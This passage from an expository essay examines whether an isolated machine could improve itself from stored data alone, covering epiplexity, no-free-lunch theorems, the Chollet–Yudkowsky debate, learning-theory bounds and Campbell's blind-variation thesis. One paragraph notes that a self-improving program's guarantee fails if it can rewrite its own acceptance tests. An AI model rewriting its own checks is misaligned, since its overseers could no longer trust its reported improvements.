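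The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers use to produce bits that look like coin tosses. Such a generator G takes a short random seed of k bits and stretches it into n bits. Any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, has only a negligible advantage ε(k) in telling the result from real coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. If U_k stands for k random bits, then Finzi and colleagues prove that

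H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c

If a generator stretches a thousand-bit random seed into a million bits, and an observer with limited computing time can distinguish the output from random bits only negligibly better than chance, time-bounded entropy rises by nearly 999,000 bits. Ordinary entropy, which ignores computing time, stays at a thousand bits. So a fixed procedure with no input except its seed can create a large amount of information, as measured by an observer with limited computing time.

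But this is only information in the sense of unpredictability. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of such a generator has almost no epiplexity. A machine that filled its disks with pseudorandom bits would have much more data that it couldn't predict, but it would understand nothing new. Their theorem about structure is far weaker. It shows that if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The proof does not identify any such data. The evidence that computation can create a lot of structure to learn is mainly experimental.

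### Three rules for a row of cells

Finding P* exactly would mean searching through all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which records how badly a network predicts as its training goes on. Let Z_i be the data at step i, P_i the network just before it trains on them, and P_M the network at the end. The estimate is

Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

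Each term is the network's loss, in bits, when it first encountered a piece of data, minus the finished network's loss on the same piece. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a network starts at 8 bits per piece and improves steadily to 3 over a million pieces, the estimate is 2.5 million bits. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time.

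This method is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give a reliable bound, and because nothing guarantees that the program whose length it estimates would run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a student network on the output of a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. Its figures are usually several times lower, but the two methods tend to rank data sets in the same order. A machine could not easily use either method as a target for its own training, which would need a low-compute signal for each batch of data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally provides one.

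Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers ran each of three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells with random starting states. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using data sets of 100 million tokens (the small units in which such models process data).

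Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's state. Each step therefore shifts the pattern one place to the right and swaps on and off, so after 48 steps the result is essentially the first row shifted 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. The models made no progress on Rule 30, so its data was completely random for them and had no measurable epiplexity.

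Rule 54 differs from rule 30 in only two of its eight outputs, but the models' predictions improved slowly and kept improving with more computing power. Of the three rules, only this one produced much structure that the models could learn. All three are equally short and take equally long to run, so a computation's length and running time don't show how much a machine could learn from it. According to Finzi and colleagues, however, a computation that is quick and simple to reverse, as with rule 15, cannot add much learnable structure.

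Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and change in regular ways when they collide. A model without time to follow all 48 steps can learn to recognise these patterns and predict the results of their collisions. In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues let some models work through the intermediate rows. With enough computing power, these models became the better choice and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the rule itself and so didn't need to learn how the patterns collide.

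*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulated market crises. A model that assesses risk can learn from the simulator's output, but if it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of that output can collapse. One can still learn from a simulator one has written, so long as running the code for every decision would take too long. Chess grandmasters similarly rely on stored patterns because working out every move from the rules would take too long.

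None of this makes the structure useful for a given task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn every collision in rule 54 and be no better at writing jokes. But there is some evidence that structure can transfer. Finzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on rules of the same general class as rule 54 helped more with other tasks than training on other rules did. They also trained some models on human chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and others with the final position first. The two formats contain exactly the same information in the classical sense, but the position-first format had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Both tasks still involve chess, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to less similar tasks.

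### What remains under the cup

The data processing inequality still holds for an observer with limited time. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), a later paper, can obscure this because it uses "epiplexity" for two quantities. The inequality applies to the first, which is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. The second is the time-limited quantity that Finzi and colleagues defined, which can grow through computation alone.

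Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both effects at once. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, a task short enough for a model to learn, but hid the first h cells of each starting row. The model had to predict the final row one cell at a time, and saw the correct answer after each prediction. It learned to use these answers to narrow down the values of the hidden cells, which is harder than applying the rule. The computing power needed grew exponentially with h, and epiplexity rose too. But the model's total loss on each row settled at h bits, one for every hidden cell, because the model could not learn the hidden values in advance through training.

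Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain how the two effects fit together. Suppose a machine's memory holds a list of n entries, which are all 0 except for a single 1, and the machine needs to know where the 1 is. The list contains the complete answer, which is worth log₂ n bits. A machine with time to inspect only b entries gains, on average,

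log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

Identifying the correct entry in a list of 1,024 provides 10 bits of information. A machine that can inspect half of the entries gains 5.5 bits on average, and one that can inspect all of them gains all 10. Extra computation lets a machine access more of what is already in its memory, but the machine can't gain more than 10 bits without new data.

The coin under the cup is the extreme case. Without the witness, the machine has no data that depend on how the coin landed, so any deterministic program gives the same answer for heads and tails and is wrong in one of the two cases. If the machine guesses at random, it will be right half the time, and more computing power will not improve on that.

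Suppose instead that the machine has a video of the coin's first moments in the air. A slow machine might get nothing from it. A faster one that knew mechanics well might measure the spin, work out the flight and confidently predict the landing. It would seem to have created information about the coin, although all of it was already in the video and the machine's knowledge of mechanics. This is why it is hard to say how far an isolated machine could get with a large store of data, since nobody knows how much the data imply until somebody has done the computing.

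*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes how running a simulation, such as those physicists use to generate particle collisions, makes structure that is only implicit in a theory usable by people and machines. In science, the same evidence often fits more than one theory. A machine with two theories that fit all the evidence so far could simulate both and find an experiment in which they predict different results, but it would still have to wait for somebody to do the experiment.

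## What do learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out?

If two theories fit all the evidence so far, a machine that can't run an experiment can still choose one of them. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method of choosing does better than any other on average, if every possible world counts equally. In 1996 David Wolpert published the theorem for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. In 1997 he and William Macready published one for search, in which a program tries options one at a time to find a good one. Some people have taken these theorems to show that no machine could be generally intelligent, let alone make itself more intelligent.

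### Three closed boxes

Each of three boxes contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements, from 000 to 111. A program may open two boxes, and wins if it finds a 1. If it opens the first two, it loses only with 000 and 001, so it wins in six of the eight arrangements. A more flexible program might open the first box, then the third if it found a 0 or the second if it found a 1. It loses only with 000 and 010, so it also wins in six. There are twelve possible plans, because a program has three choices for its first box and then two choices for its second after each possible result. Each of the twelve wins in exactly six arrangements.

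Now the program has to predict what is in the box it left closed. Two arrangements match what it has seen, one with a 0 in that box and one with a 1, so any prediction is right in one arrangement and wrong in the other.

The theorem for search extends this to any finite number of boxes and possible contents. Let f be an arrangement, a a method of choosing which box to open next, and d the list of contents that the method finds in its first m boxes. Then the sum over all arrangements

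Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every method a. With three boxes and two openings, each of the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 comes up in exactly two arrangements, whichever plan the program follows. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains that two methods therefore do equally well on average by any measure of performance calculated from the list, such as the best value found. The theorem assumes that a method never opens the same box twice. It also treats the problem as a black box, meaning that the program can learn about f only by making queries, which here means opening boxes.

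*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a no-free-lunch result for learning by counting. Suppose an unknown function gives each of n inputs one of k values, and a learner has seen the values of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen input, each possible value occurs in k^(n−m−1) of these functions, or one in k of them. Averaged over these functions, the learner's predictions for unseen inputs are therefore no better than chance, however it uses its data.

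### A program that rewrites itself between queries

A program that modifies itself between boxes does no better. Suppose it opens the first box, thinks for a year, replaces its search procedure with a much more sophisticated one, and only then opens another box. For each number it might find in the first box, all this thinking still leads it to open one particular box. Its choices therefore make up one of the twelve plans, each of which wins in six of the eight arrangements. If the program uses random numbers, it follows a mixture of the twelve plans, which also wins six times in eight on average.

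Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a program that switches training methods partway through is still a single learning algorithm, because one rule determines what it does next from everything it has seen. *Odds Law* (2026) extends the result to systems that break problems into parts, vote among several answers or check their answers. Averaged over all problems, such a system is exactly as reliable as the basic solvers it uses.

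The theorem also covers a machine that learns from experience which methods work. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating each complete problem as a single data point. Suppose a program has opened every box in a thousand sets of three, and the first box always held a 1. Among all the possible sequences of sets that begin this way, the first box of the next set holds a 0 exactly as often as a 1. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the general difficulty that a procedure for choosing procedures is itself a procedure, with its own assumptions.

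In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have outperformed Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Without some assumption about the world, that record is no reason to expect Smith's algorithms to stay ahead, even if Jones's only search at random. A machine that keeps a new version of itself because the new version beat the old one on past problems relies on the same kind of assumption.

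### What makes one method better than another

Wolpert also gives a formula for how well a method does when some problems are more likely than others. The probability that method a reaches performance φ after m queries is

P(φ | a, m) = Σ_f P(f) × D_a(f)

P(f) is the probability that the world presents problem f, and D_a(f) is the probability that the method reaches φ on that problem. Multiplying these two values for each problem and adding up the results gives what mathematicians call an inner product. P(f) depends only on the world and D_a(f) only on the method, and the method does well if D_a(f) is high for the problems the world is likely to present.

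Suppose the arrangement 100 comes up half the time, and the other seven share the remaining half equally. A program that opens the first two boxes now wins about 86% of the time, and one that opens the last two wins about 43%. If all eight arrangements were equally likely, both would win 75% of the time. However many times an isolated machine changes its method, the probability of each problem stays the same. To choose a method that suits those probabilities, the machine needs information about the world or a lucky assumption.

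Stored data can provide such information, but a machine also needs an assumption to use them. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on held-back data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the most errors. The two do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

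In the box example, one rule predicts that each box holds the same number as the box before it, and a rival rule predicts the opposite number. A program opens the first two boxes and predicts the third with whichever rule was right about the second. It is correct when the pattern continues, as in 000, 111, 010 and 101. A program that uses the rule that failed is correct for the other four arrangements, because the pattern breaks in all of them.

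No scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct problems where it beats cross-validation. But he says nobody has managed to formally state the assumption that makes cross-validation better. The joke program from earlier sections relies on this assumption when it tests a rule about puns on held-out transcripts.

A system that observes the world needs the assumption just as much. If every arrangement were equally likely, opening one box would reveal nothing about the others. Even after a million experiments, a laboratory in such a world could not predict the next result better than chance. The theorems therefore show that any system needs a prior that suits its world, whether or not it receives feedback. They don't show that isolated systems in particular cannot improve.

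### Problems with structure and problems with known rules

The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. Wolpert uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and warns against reading it as a belief that all problems are equally likely. McDermott informally divides functions into those whose structure helps a search method, those whose structure misleads it, and those with effectively no structure, which are by far the most numerous. A method can do well on the problems people care about and offset this by doing badly on misleading problems that nobody ever meets.

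Under a sharper version of the theorem, all methods perform equally on a smaller set of problems, by every measure, only if rearranging the contents of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Suppose exactly one of the three boxes holds a 1. The possible arrangements are 100, 010 and 001, which meet this condition, and every plan that opens two boxes wins in two of the three. If 001 can't occur, the set no longer meets the condition, because moving the 1 to the third box gives an arrangement outside the set. A program that opens the first two boxes then always wins.

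McDermott reports that several common types of problem have been proved to lack this symmetry, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a number of cities). One method can therefore be better than another on these problems. But as Wolpert points out, we can't work out which method to use just from knowing that the problems are not all equally likely.

The theorem for search also counts only queries, not computing time. Suppose a program must find a factor of 8,051 but can only submit numbers and receive "yes" or "no". It has to try one candidate after another. A program that is given the question itself can calculate both factors without submitting any candidates, because 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

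So the theorem does not limit what a machine can work out from known rules. A chess program that looks further ahead isn't querying an unknown function, and neither is a program that works out a faster way to sort. The theorem would apply to such a program only if it ignored the known rules and treated the problem as a black box.

### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the ordered world

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. Chollet doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He argued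 that improving a brain alone could not raise intelligence without limit, any more than a faster conveyor belt could do so for a factory's output. In his view, the mind would have to develop together with its senses, body and environment.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay, called the theorem trivial, and objected to using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, similarly objects that a general AI would need to do well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure.

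Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked this objection out in detail in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky's main example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

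Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that a coin's next flip is heads is one half before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule follows from a prior on which every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. If every sequence of flips is equally likely instead, the probability stays at one half even after a thousand heads in a row.

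If a coin is fair, Laplace's rule does slightly worse than always predicting fifty-fifty, with an expected extra loss of only about 4 bits over a thousand flips. If the coin instead lands heads 73% of the time, the rule saves about 150 bits. A learner can therefore gain a lot in an ordered world while risking only a very small loss in a disordered one.

Some methods suit a wider range of ordered worlds than others. A program that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn other biases. A human can also notice a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction as the most general method. It is an ideal method that considers every pattern a program could produce and favours shorter programs. In the same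 sense, a human is more general than an octopus, and can walk on the Moon because the laws of nature people learned on Earth also hold there.

Yudkowsky is right that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out machines more general than people, since the same argument would rule out people being more general than octopuses. But Chollet's point about the environment doesn't depend on the theorem. Predictions from Laplace's rule improve only with data from actual coin flips, and Yudkowsky agrees that getting from a broad prior to a specific problem takes some experience. He disputes that it takes a lot of experience, or that collecting it must be slow.

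The reply is weaker where it compares general reasoning with Go. AlphaGo Zero learned to play far better than any human in three days of games against itself, and Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between this and learning how to do science. He adds that human civilisation also taught itself, since it had no aliens to learn from. But civilisation could observe crops, stars and diseases, whereas a program can learn Go or chess without observing the world because the rules let it check exactly who won.

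Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster inside a virtual world. They have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might become only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. He offers no calculation for this figure. The researchers would lack the observations that they need if Chollet's argument is right.

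### Free lunches for a champion

Competition between players creates an exception to the theorem for search. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready considered players that practise together to prepare one of them, the champion, for a later opponent. The champion chooses a move, and the opponent then chooses the reply that is worst for the champion, so a move is worth only its lowest payoff across all possible replies.

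In their smallest example, the champion has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations pays the champion either ½ or 1, so there are sixteen possible payoff tables. During practice, the players try both moves against the second reply, and the first move earns ½ while the second earns 1. The first move can't be worth more than ½. The second is worth either ½ or 1, depending on the untried first reply, so it is worth ¾ on average.

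The champion should choose the second move. If players always practise in this way, a champion that picks the more promising move averages about 0.69 over all sixteen tables, compared with about 0.56 for one that picks the less promising move. So one method beats another even when every payoff table counts equally.

The champion gains because its final score depends on a worst case, so a single bad result can be enough to reject a move. It does not predict the untried payoffs any better than chance. Similarly, a chess player who finds one winning reply to an attack doesn't need to look at the others. The theorem still holds in ordinary search, where the score depends only on the values found. Wolpert and Macready note that it also holds for the usual kind of coevolution in biology, since that process produces no champion to face a final opponent.

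How the players practise matters as well. Suppose there are a hundred replies to each move, payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the players get a hundred practice games. Without any practice, a champion can expect a worst-case payoff of about 0.010. This rises to about 0.014 if the players spend all their games on the replies to a single move, but hardly rises if they try one reply to each of a hundred moves. The advantage is tiny when payoffs have no pattern, so the theorem's exception can't by itself explain why practice makes programs so good at real games.

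### "Conservation of information"

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks have used the no-free-lunch theorems to support a broader claim, which they call conservation of information. On this view, a search can do better than blind guessing only if it exploits information about the problem, and that information has to come from somewhere. They measure it by comparing the search's probability of success, q, with that of a single random guess, p:

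I₊ = log₂(q/p)

If a random guess finds the target once in 1,024 attempts and a search finds it half the time, the search has 9 bits of this "active information".

Ewert and Marks (2017), in *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches*, argue that Wolpert and Macready's champions do not escape the principle. In one of their examples, a company tests eight insecticides on nine pests to find a product that kills them all. The company can stop testing a product after its first failure, so it needs only 22 of the 72 possible tests. The choice of the next test matters, as it did for the champion, but each test gives only part of the information about a product.

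Ewert and Marks compare this with a full test, which tries a product on all nine pests at once. They prove that for any method that uses partial tests, some method that uses the same number of full tests does at least as well. By the original theorem, all methods that use full tests are equally good on average. Without information about the problem, a search that makes Q queries can therefore gain only about log₂ Q bits, or about 20 bits for a million queries.

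This doesn't refute Wolpert and Macready, and Ewert and Marks accept that some ways of choosing partial tests are better than others. They prove, unsurprisingly, that full tests would be better still, and they acknowledge that partial tests often either take fewer resources or are the only ones available.

The more important objection is that useful information about a problem can be very easy to get. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred tries. Supporters of conservation of information can fairly count the click as information about the problem, but the thief only has to know what a click means to get the combination from the lock.

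Ebtekar and colleagues apply similar reasoning to evolution. They imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive one number, and only those whose output equals that number survive. If the original population contained every possible function equally often, only one in nineteen of the creatures that survive the first three days will be right about a new number on the fourth. If simple functions were more common at the start, many more will survive, because "return the input" is a very simple function.

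In real chemistry, simple mechanisms form more often than complicated ones. Evolution can therefore start with a useful bias that comes from physics and that nobody designed for the problem. Conservation of information may be a valid way to track the information a search uses, but it doesn't show that the initial information must be large or must come from an intelligent being. An isolated machine with a modest bias towards simple patterns might likewise do a great deal with its data.

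### How many examples a learner needs

Learning theory assumes that a learner chooses from a limited class of rules, so it doesn't average over every possible rule. It calculates how many examples the learner needs to choose well. The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

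For example, a fairground ride may admit everyone above a certain height. Such rules have a VC dimension of 1. For any one person, some height limit admits them and another turns them away, but no limit admits the shorter of two people and turns away the taller. If the ride can have both a minimum and a maximum height, the dimension is 2.

Suppose the correct rule is in a class of VC dimension d. A learner wants to be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases, and wants to succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of random examples it needs is on the order of

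(d + log 1/δ) / ε

If d is 1,000, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the formula gives about 100,000 examples, up to a constant factor, regardless of how much computing power is available.

Suppose 1,000 rare cases together make up 4% of everything the learner will meet. The class allows any combination of answers to them, so the learner can't infer one answer from the others. If it has seen only half of the rare cases, it has to guess about the other half, which make up 2% of what it meets, and on average it gets half of those wrong. Its overall error is then 1%. A faster computer would produce the guesses sooner but would not make them more accurate. The learner needs about 17,000 random examples to see half of the rare cases.

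If no rule in the class is perfect, learning takes more examples. According to a standard bound that Wang and colleagues use, the gap between the learner's error and the lowest error possible in the class shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the gap takes four times as many.

These are worst-case figures for examples that arrive at random, and a learner that can choose its examples may need far fewer. At the fairground, it could ask about a person of middling height, then keep asking about someone in the middle of the range that remains. Seven questions would locate the height limit precisely enough for the learner to be wrong about fewer than 1% of people, while random examples would take on the order of a hundred. Thinking can therefore greatly reduce the number of observations a system needs, but this learner still needs the answers to its seven questions.

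Learning theory also doesn't determine which class of functions to use. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, fits both an obvious rule and a complicated polynomial. Preferring small classes doesn't solve this problem. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the obvious rule and a cubic formula each belong to a class of only 361 functions, so the learner still needs a prior to choose between them.

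Wang and colleagues apply the theory to programs that change their own class of rules. One program in their paper uses a polynomial to classify cases as yes or no, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. A higher degree always fits the stored examples at least as well. With ten different examples, a polynomial of degree nine can match any set of answers, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the program will be right about new cases. If a program can keep extending its class without limit, no finite number of examples guarantees that it learns well. Each change may seem to help even as the program becomes steadily less able to learn.

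Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two tests. The new version has to stay within a limit on VC dimension set in advance, and it has to reduce errors on held-back data by a clear margin. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the program's true error by at least some amount τ. If R₀ is the program's error at the start and R* is the lowest error possible within the limit, the number of accepted changes is at most

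(R₀ − R*) / τ

A program that starts with an error of 30%, can at best reach 10%, and accepts only changes that lower the error by at least one percentage point can make at most twenty such changes. Each change is guaranteed to be an improvement and requires no new observations, but the process has to end, and it uses up what the stored data can show. A small set of held-back examples can't confirm small improvements, because the difference might be luck. The program can reuse the same examples if it fixes the limit and the margins before looking at them. The guarantee also fails if the program can rewrite the two tests, so something must prevent it from doing that.

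Changing the computer makes much less difference. Wang and colleagues show that moving a learner to any other general-purpose computer changes how long it takes to process examples, but not how many it needs, up to a constant factor.

### The ceiling set by prior and data

If someone considers every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees four heads, the best prediction is a probability of 5/6 for another head. More computation would not produce a better prediction from the same prior and the same flips. This suggests that, in general, a system's prior and data fix the best performance it can expect, and computation only brings it closer to that limit. The system might still do better by luck, or worse because its prior doesn't suit the world.

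Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this that holds whatever data the world produces. They take Solomonoff induction as the ideal predictor, and give it access to everything an observer already has, such as stored files and programs. They call this the observer's "information vantage point", written q. Let L be the total loss of a predictor on some data x, so that a lower L means better predictions. For any rival predictor p,

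L(ideal, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + c

Here c is a constant, and I_q(p : x) is the information about x that the rival's code contains beyond what is in q. A rival can therefore do much better than the ideal only if its code already contains some of the answers. For example, a program for predicting football results could do so if its code included next season's scores.

A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such a rival from q, even if it uses random numbers. Like the data processing inequality, this theorem also applies to a machine that redesigns itself, because the machine is still running a program it already has.

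However, no computer can run the ideal predictor, and even approximating it takes an enormous amount of computation. One approximation is to run every possible program side by side and give the shorter ones more time. But to compete with a particular program, this method needs about twice as much time for every extra bit in that program's length, so ten more bits multiply the time by about a thousand. Real systems therefore have to find good programs in other ways, and a better search method can bring large gains without any new data.

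Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Its inventors used mathematical reasoning and data, much of which people could in principle have worked out or obtained long before. The researchers suggest that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it, though they leave open how much of the design is a historical accident. A thinker in 1960 could not have worked out later fashions in art and politics, or what astronomers would see through new telescopes.

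*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that theory allows a system to improve itself only up to a limit unless it receives new resources from outside. But the survey counts computing power among these resources, along with data and contact with an environment. More computing power can bring a system much closer to an ideal predictor's performance, though not beyond it. No general method can calculate how close the system has come, because that would require running the ideal predictor.

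## Does every discovery need trial and error?

No computer can run the ideal predictor, so a real machine has to search for better programs. The search time depends on how much the machine learns from each attempt, and a small puzzle shows how widely that time can vary.

A program has to find a hidden string of 20 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 2^20 possible strings, a little over a million. If the program submits complete strings and receives only "right" or "wrong", it can do no better than try them one by one, which takes about half a million tries on average. The first answer gives about 0.00002 bits of information, because it is almost certain to be "wrong".

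Now suppose every try returns the number of correct bits. The program submits any string, flips the first bit and submits the result. It keeps the change if the score rises and flips the bit back if the score falls. By doing the same with each of the other bits, it finds the whole string in at most 21 evaluations.

Small steps achieve nothing without a score. A random 20-bit string has 10 correct bits on average, and the average is still 10 after any number of random flips. A program that started with 15 correct bits would tend to lose some of them, since its next flip would hit a correct bit three times out of four.

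Gradual improvement therefore needs a signal that shows which changes help, but the signal need not come from the world. If the string records twenty coin tosses in a locked room, only somebody who has seen the coins can provide the score. If the task is to set twenty switches to meet as many conditions as possible from a written list, the machine can count exactly how many it has met. A program could also score its guesses at the coin tosses by comparing them with a string it already favours. That score would reach 20 within 21 evaluations, but the guesses would still get an average of 10 tosses right.

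Sometimes a program doesn't need to search. If it has the information that the string is the product of 853 and 971 written in binary, it can multiply the two numbers and get all 20 bits right the first time. Some psychologists and philosophers have nevertheless held that all new knowledge comes from trial and error.

### Campbell and Popper

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that creative thinking works the way natural selection does, by "blind variation and selective retention". This process needs a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected.

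Campbell (1997) restates the argument in *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*. A modern physicist knows vastly more about the environment than a virus-like ancestor did, and no outside source supplied that knowledge at any point in the line of descent. Any step that existing knowledge could foresee would only have used what the ancestors already had, so real gains must have come from explorations that went beyond foresight. The successful explorations began as blindly as the failures, and the environment determined which ones succeeded.

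People can find a door by sight, without first walking into the walls. Campbell argued that shortcuts such as eyesight came from earlier blind trials, and that each shortcut still contains blind trials. A blind person's cane, a ship's sonar and a bat's squeaks all replace collisions with probes that involve less effort and risk. Campbell called such substitutes "vicarious". The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, explains that a system can use stored knowledge to reject a bad trial internally before testing it in the environment. For example, a hiker who remembers slipping on wet moss can rule out a foothold without stepping on it.

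The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view from the problem of induction. No number of observations can prove a general theory, so on Popper's account scientists make conjectures, try to refute them, and provisionally keep the ones that survive. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) describes how Popper used this account against the "bucket theory" of the mind, the idea that knowledge flows in through the senses. Popper thought nobody could anticipate the solution to an unsolved problem except by a lucky accident.

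A calculation may be enough to refute a mathematical conjecture, whereas refuting a theory about nature takes an observation. For example, one might conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, because it is prime for every n from 0 to 39. But when n is 40, it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An isolated machine could make and refute this conjecture within a fraction of a second. So even if Popper was right that knowledge grows through conjecture and refutation, it doesn't follow that a machine has to observe the world to gain knowledge.

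### How much luck is involved

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the comparison with evolution. Kruel grants that intelligence has advantages: it pursues goals, thinks ahead, experiments directly, copies other people's solutions and can jump gaps that evolution can't. But Kruel thinks it still depends on "dumb luck", just as evolution does, for discoveries that nobody knew to look for. The essay compares intelligence to a searchlight. If each discovery lies further away than the last, a brighter light may still not reach the next one, and self-improvement could require too many resources to continue.

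Kruel's comparison doesn't show that intelligence has only a small advantage, because two searches can both involve chance and still differ by a factor of tens of thousands. In the hidden string example, a program with a score needs no luck to finish within 21 tries, while a program without one needs a great deal of luck to finish within a thousand. The worry about growing distances is harder to dismiss, though Kruel doesn't measure them.

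Some of the advantage comes from carrying out trials in thought. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, calls this the method of models and illustrates it with the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each used the irregular motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be. Their calculations took months with pencil and paper, while searching the sky by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

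The calculations relied on observations of Uranus, and astronomers had to observe Neptune to confirm that it was there. Le Verrier later used the same method to try to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and predicted a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the irregularity instead. Trials in a model are fast, but they can't show that the model is wrong about the world.

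Thought can also pass through stages that would be fatal in nature. Each generation has to survive and reproduce, so evolution can't make an animal worse for a thousand generations in order to make it much better later. An engineer working on paper can remove half the parts of an engine, leave the design unworkable for a week, and then put in something better.

A defender of Campbell could reply that people only seem to choose their ideas sensibly, while the mind blindly shuffles ideas below awareness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed something like this. If it were true, people who take a longer break from a problem should have more insights, because their minds have more time to shuffle ideas. Kronfeldner reports experiments from 1995 by Colleen Seifert and colleagues in which longer breaks did not lead to more insights. Insight became more likely when people had reached an impasse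 and then happened on a useful clue during the break.

This result is evidence against hidden shuffling, but it also slightly weakens the case that an isolated machine could make discoveries, because the clues came from outside the person's head. A machine could look for clues in stored text or in its work on other problems, but the experiments don't show whether that would work as well.

### Fact or definition?

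Whether Campbell was right depends on what "blind" means, and Kronfeldner separates three meanings. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely. It is undirected if a variant's usefulness doesn't affect its chance of appearing, which is what biologists mean when they call mutation blind. It is unjustified if nobody knows beforehand whether the variant will work.

Mutations can be undirected in the biological sense even if some are more common than others. Suppose gene version A mutates into version a at rate u, and a mutates back into A at rate v. The mutation is directed only if u is greater than v *because* a is fitter than A. If u is greater for a chemical reason unrelated to fitness, the mutation is still undirected.

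Scientific guesses fail this test. When the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring, his knowledge of chemistry helped him come up with the idea, and he used the same knowledge to evaluate it. Good ideas were therefore more likely to occur to him because they were good by that standard. Popper himself had accepted by 1974 that guesses are guided in this way. Guesses are still blind in the third sense, but so is any discovery by definition, since nobody can discover an answer they already know. Kronfeldner concludes that defending Campbell's claim in this way makes it trivial, which seems right.

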